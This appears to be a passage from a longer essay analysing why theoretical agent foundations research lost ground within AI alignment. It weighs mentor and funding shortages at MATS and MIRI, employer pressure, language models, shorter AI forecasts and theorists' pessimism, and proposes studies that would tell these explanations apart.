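Suppose 30 able people apply, mentors have time for 12, and there is money for five. Doubling the mentors' time would still produce five new theorists, while doubling the money would produce ten. More mentors would help only if there were money for more than 12 people. All 25 people who missed out could truthfully say that they had no mentor, even though the shortage of money was what limited the number of places.

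People who applied to mentor at MATS in winter 2024–25 wanted about 2.6 fellows each on average. At that rate, the 15 applicants in the agency track would have wanted about 38 fellows, and the track got 10. The 24 interpretability applicants would have wanted about 61 and got 18. Both tracks had far more offers of supervision than places, and theorists did only slightly worse. But MATS may have considered some of the applicants poor mentors, and much of the agency track was experimental.

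Agent foundations itself was short of both money and supervision. Vanessa Kosoy could not fund a mentorship program, and Alex Altair struggled to keep up with four fellows at Dovetail.

MATS's choice of mentors could have added to the shortage, since only one of its 12 advisors in winter 2024–25 worked on agent foundations. For summer 2025, MATS added at least five advisors, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had publicly discussed how to expand agent foundations. If the panel had been keeping theorists out, his addition should have helped them. Agency's share changed little, from 14 percent of technical fellows that winter to 16 percent of technical posters the following summer, but this comparison covers only one new advisor over a few months.

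The evidence on whether talent was scarce is mixed. In 2018, MIRI turned away most of the strong applicants to its summer program, yet found theorists harder to hire than engineers. Perhaps many people were good enough to start training as theorists but far fewer were ready to do the research.

### What happened first

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, thinks the move toward experiments began long before MATS. In *What just happened* (2026), he dates a partial shift to around the time OpenAI started, in late 2015, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy became active in alignment. An early sign was the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author was Dario Amodei.

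Ngo's main example is Paul Christiano, who had written several agent foundations papers. He came to believe that developers might build human-level AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, so he argued for prosaic alignment. He then joined OpenAI and worked on training models with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer.

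Christiano, an established theorist, turned to experiments years before MIRI stopped its training programs, as one would expect if there was a common cause. But he later returned to theory at ARC, so working with language models did not permanently discourage him from doing theory. Ngo also wrote this history a decade later, and he is a critic of the empirical turn who is excited about agent foundations.

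In Stephen McAleese's headcounts, most of the fall in agent foundations' share came before 2023, while the number of potential mentors was steady or rising. The decline therefore cannot have started because the number of mentors fell, but it could have started because there were too few of them or because they taught too little.

To keep its 2017 share, agent foundations would have needed about 57 FTEs in 2023, up from 12 in 2017. If each of those 12 had supervised two people a year for six years, they would have trained 144, and fewer than a third of the trainees would have had to stay in the field. Employing 45 more theorists at $150,000 each, the lowest salary ARC advertised in early 2022, would have cost $6.75 million a year, more than MIRI's total spending in 2019. At the $25 an hour that Dovetail later paid its fellows, they would have cost about $2.3 million a year.

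Not all of MIRI's theorists taught much, and MIRI chose not to expand their team. It began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, while donors were still giving it major support. So the leaders of MIRI, the field's main employer of theorists, lost confidence in this research before they ran short of money or theorists.

Mentors were probably not the only thing missing, since there seems to have been little demand for the people MIRI had already trained or employed. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, wrote that he would have been excited for Vivek Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen, Peter Barnett, James Lucassen and Thomas Kwa to continue their empirical agent foundations research at MIRI. Barnett had moved to technical governance work at MIRI. Abram Demski, a much more experienced researcher, was looking for funding after MIRI's theory team left in 2024.

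These cases fit falling demand better than a simple shortage of mentors, but they are few and all come from one organization. Some theorists, such as Kosoy, also kept offering to teach without secure funding, which suggests that a lack of jobs did not drive all of them away.

### What Kidd and Habryka disagreed about

In an online discussion in late 2025, Kidd argued with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, about how MATS had changed. Someone had complained that half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disagreed, and thought people were instead noticing that mentors and their research agendas had become less theoretical and more empirical.

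Kidd expected that, compared with three years earlier, the average fellow now spent much more time on experiments relative to reading about AI safety strategy, and he approved. He thought the share of fellows who were strong Connectors had fallen, but their number had generally grown because MATS tried to choose mentors with varied research. For example, if MATS had grown from 31 fellows with 10 Connectors to 98 fellows with 15, the number of Connectors would have risen by half while their share fell from 32 to 15 percent.

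Habryka thought MATS was responding to the employers with the most resources. Many applicants want jobs at AI companies, which are among the best-paid and most prestigious in the world, so a program that supplies those companies is under pressure to train people who can do machine-learning research. Habryka compared this to training line workers when the field also needed executives. Kidd had pointed out that mentors were rating their fellows more highly than before, but Habryka suspected this was just because MATS had more mentors who wanted machine-learning skill and had become better at finding people who had it.

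Kidd largely accepted this reading of the ratings. He said more and more mentors mainly wanted fellows who could carry out research well, and he saw this as a strength of the program. He also thought mentors might come to value strategic knowledge more as AI took over some of the Iterators' work. Better AI agents, he added, could make Connectors' theoretical ideas easier to test. Habryka doubted that categories such as Iterator and Connector captured anything important.

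Habryka cared most about whether fellows understood AI risk and took it seriously, and a mathematician might do neither, so their disagreement was not mainly about mathematics. Still, the argument about employers applies to theorists too. MATS had decided in 2024 to favor the Iterators that employers wanted. But it accepted agency mentors at about its average rate that winter, so employers' influence does not show up as a simple bias against them. Employers may have influenced the pool earlier, by determining which researchers had jobs and agendas of their own and could apply to mentor at all.

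Kidd's account does not establish why mentors became more empirical. Employers may have paid for experiments, experiments may have become more informative, or theorists may have stopped offering to teach. MATS had theory mentors when it was small, but it later grew mostly in other subjects.

### Whom the field recruits and rewards

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth blamed much of the decline on recruitment and rewards. He thinks most researchers work on problems where progress is easy instead of those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

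In one of Wentworth's examples, two new computer science graduates each spend a few months on alignment. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the subject of ARC's 2022 contest. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether he has made humanity safer.

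Suppose 50 people start theoretical work and 50 start experiments, and a funder twice renews only the grants of those who have results. If 20 percent of the theorists and 60 percent of the experimenters have results each time, two theorists and 18 experimenters remain. Theory's share falls from 50 to 10 percent even though the funder applies the same rule to everyone. If good mentors doubled the theorists' success rate to 40 percent, eight theorists would remain and theory's share would be 31 percent, so mentors would slow the decline without preventing it.

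Wentworth also thinks that people avoid hard problems before any funder gets involved. In another example, Carol realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to proceed without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Her colleagues praise that work, so she has little reason to try again.

Wentworth blames this partly on student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. These groups had supplied many newcomers, most of them fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth says that progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, but that the skills matter more than the diploma. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree. After trying to train people, Wentworth concluded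 that nothing could replace years of technical study.

If this is right, more mentors would do little for theory unless the field also recruited different people. The results of two programs fit this argument. None of Refine's five participants found a radically new approach, and Dovetail's fellows spent most of their first three months catching up. The ELK contest is harder to reconcile with it, since ARC rewarded dozens of proposals on the problem that defeats Alice, though even a useful proposal is far from a solution.

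Two later reviews of the essay disagreed about its value. One reviewer said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows and that choosing tractable problems is often sensible, and disliked the speculation about why other researchers thought as they did. The other found the account of recruitment and avoidance insightful, but argued that people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem.

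A commenter attributed physicists' confidence instead to experiments, which usually show later whether a theory is right and so may make it easier to start on hard problems. Physicists have had much more trouble agreeing about string theory, where such tests are lacking. If the commenter is right, physicists who moved to alignment might lose some of their advantage.

Wentworth also describes how employers can shape a field's ideas. In this scenario, a company leader who wants to build advanced AI quickly consults two safety thinkers. One says that racing ahead is incompatible with safety, while the other's views allow for some racing. The leader adopts a version of the more convenient view and hires people to work on it. Employers then provide jobs for one kind of research even though no one has shown that the other kind is mistaken.

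### "Reverse MATS"

If senior theorists are scarce, the field can train new ones or recruit senior researchers from other subjects. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (2023), a written conversation with Gietelink Oldenziel and Nora Ammann, Matt MacDermott suggested a way to recruit such researchers. MacDermott first called the idea "Anti-MATS," then renamed it "Reverse MATS" because people thought someone in the conversation opposed MATS.

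Under the plan, juniors who knew the alignment literature but lacked mentors would introduce experienced academics to the field. A junior might become a research assistant to an expert in information theory or complexity science. Together they would look for connections between the expert's subject and alignment that could become new research agendas.

The junior would also save the senior researcher from basic mistakes. For example, most people in alignment know that a model may not end up pursuing the goal its developers rewarded during training. A busy professor might miss this and spend months on a plan that assumes it will. The professor could teach the junior how to do research in a mature field.

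Ammann agreed about the problem but disagreed that juniors should be central to the solution. Ammann thought that academics first needed a way to see how their expertise applied, and that workshops, conferences and personal networks would work better than open applications. Ammann had also seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency without connecting them to AI risk. MacDermott replied that it might be better to show academics the basic problems of alignment and let them decide whether agency was the right place to start.

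MacDermott expected the easiest recruits to be people who worked in closely related subjects or had friends in the field. He believed Daniel Murfet, who later joined Timaeus, was one example. He thought strangers would be much harder to persuade, partly because there was no good introduction that made a common-sense case for basic research on agency and that an academic could cite to justify a project.

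Academics' doubts about alignment were another obstacle. Most of them considered the field very fringe until quite recently, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. This may help explain why so few mathematics professors became alignment mentors, even though universities had plenty of people with the right training.

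Gietelink Oldenziel thought that money would not persuade academics, and that they had to believe a problem was interesting, that they could make progress on it and that their own methods would work. The UK AI Security Institute's large fund later attracted many academics, but the institute also published specific research questions, so it offered ideas as well as money. Even if many applicants proposed experiments, the response suggests that the field could recruit mentors beyond the people already working in alignment.

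The proposal also shows what some people in the field believed at the end of 2023. MacDermott described a large pool of juniors without mentorship, and Gietelink Oldenziel said many promising young people were wasting energy rediscovering what others already knew. They knew the problem firsthand, but they gave no counts. They assumed agent foundations was valuable and were discussing how to strengthen it, and they did not ask whether the juniors would find jobs after training.

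### Language models and shorter forecasts

Several developments could have made theory less attractive even if its mentors had stayed. Researchers could experiment on GPT-3 from 2020, and later models displayed more of the behavior they worried about. Ngo, despite favoring agent foundations, says Christiano correctly predicted that AI could advance this far without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence.

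Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), doubting that Christiano's mathematical work at ARC would succeed. Nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude fixes, so Aschenbrenner expected alignment progress to come the same way. The argument is plausible for ordinary improvements in behavior but weaker for rare or deliberately hidden failures, which tests may miss. ARC chose its methods with rare failures in mind.

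The dates suggest that language models contributed to the decline but did not start it. Agent foundations' share had already fallen somewhat between 2017 and 2020. It fell by more than half in the next three years, when GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. But MIRI's training programs also stopped and the first large fellowships began during that period, so the headcounts cannot separate these effects.

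Forecasts of the time until advanced AI also became shorter. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, MIRI (2024) found a median forecast of nine years until artificial general intelligence and a mean of 14.6 years. Some staff had become more pessimistic because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made it seem more plausible to them that developers could build dangerous AI with few or no new advances in algorithms.

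When people expect advanced AI sooner, careers that require long training lose the largest share of their useful years. Suppose a theorist needs six years of training before producing useful work and an experimenter needs one. If both expect advanced AI in 15 years, the theorist has nine useful years and the experimenter has 14. If they expect it in nine years, the theorist has three and the experimenter has eight, a loss of two thirds for the theorist and less than half for the experimenter. Potential mentors face a similar calculation, because their students also need six years of training.

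Forecasts that human-level AI was near can't explain the earliest part of the decline. Ngo remembers Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that human-level AI might be about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at DeepMind, except its cofounder Shane Legg, was sympathetic. Such forecasts probably mattered more from 2020 onward, when MIRI's leaders decided their research was moving too slowly.

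Defenders of mathematical research argue that forecasts are uncertain, and that if AI arrives very soon, other kinds of alignment research may not succeed in time either. They also expect theory to matter more for systems far beyond human ability, even if experiments are enough to make the first human-level systems safe. Someone who accepts these arguments might still take a first job in experimental research and hope to return to theory later.

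### Few results, few people and little hope

Critics offer a simpler explanation, that theory lost people because it produced few testable results. An outsider who replied at length to Altair's *Agent foundations* asked why a branch of mathematics with no clear bearing on AI safety should get money or status from people trying to reduce AI risk. The critic wanted to learn from the theory, for example, which parts of human or AI thinking fit the model of an agent.

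Some people close to agent foundations also doubt its usefulness. In an earlier post in the *What just happened* series, Ngo called it the only part of alignment that consistently aims for deep scientific progress. But one commenter, whose idea had led to one of the field's best-known early results, on how programs can cooperate by proving things about each other, disagreed that it was useful. The commenter loved it as mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection to the AI systems that companies were building. Another thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories as simple as those in physics.

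Ngo replied that people might have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. A problem can look hopelessly messy because nobody has found the right concepts yet. This is a reason to keep some people looking for those concepts, but it does not show that agent foundations will succeed, since some subjects really are messy.

A third commenter pointed out that only a few people had seriously tried. By McAleese's counts, agent foundations had about 80 person-years of work between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, the rest of the field put in that much about every two months. A fair comparison would therefore look at results per person, but there is no agreed way to weigh a definition or an impossibility proof against a set of experiments. A lack of results may also have driven people away, leaving fewer to produce them.

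The theorists' own pessimism probably also discouraged others. MIRI wrote that progress, including its own, had been small compared with what was needed, and that most other researchers were avoiding the central difficulties. In reply, one reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to the problem, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. The reader thought too little had been tried to justify despair, and worried that general hopelessness would make people less willing to try.

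A student who admires MIRI might conclude that alignment research is futile and go into policy. Another might decide that MIRI is wrong about the danger, and so have little reason to study the problems MIRI considers central. Neither would need a theory mentor. MIRI's pessimism could therefore reduce the number of both applicants and mentors. It also reduced demand by leading MIRI to stop hiring.

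### Data that would separate the explanations

One useful study would follow people who narrowly got or missed a place in theory. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 36 applicants who had ticked Theory and put 39 on its waitlist. Suppose that three years later, 12 of those with offers (33 percent) and four of those on the waitlist (10 percent) were doing theoretical alignment research. That would suggest that getting a place made a large difference. If the shares were similar, a lack of places would be a poor explanation for theory's decline. The study would have to check which stream had ranked each person, because many had also ticked Empirical.

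A MATS place comes with a mentor and a stipend, so this study alone could not show which of them mattered. SPAR provides mentors but no stipend, while the Long-Term Future Fund gives some grants to people who work independently. Comparing theorists from the two groups would help, although people with savings or more experience may choose differently between them. A funder could get a clearer answer by taking theorists from a waitlist and randomly giving some a mentor, some a stipend and some both.

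Employment records would test whether falling demand for theorists caused the decline. MATS could report separately what its theory and empirical alumni do, when each theorist left theory, and whether they had looked for a theory job first. If many had looked and failed to find one, a shortage of jobs was probably the main problem. If most had switched to experiments before looking, it is more likely that they had changed their minds about which research was promising. MIRI's old records could show what became of the roughly 140 people it turned away from its 2018 summer program, and how much time its theorists spent teaching before and after 2020.

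It would also help to compare alignment with theoretical computer science and statistics, which never lacked mathematical mentors. Universities have many professors in these fields who can supervise students and have secure jobs. If their students also moved toward experiments on language models after 2020, about as quickly as people in alignment did, a shortage of mentors could not be the main reason for the shift. If those students mostly stayed with theory, the small number of mentors and jobs in alignment would look much more important.
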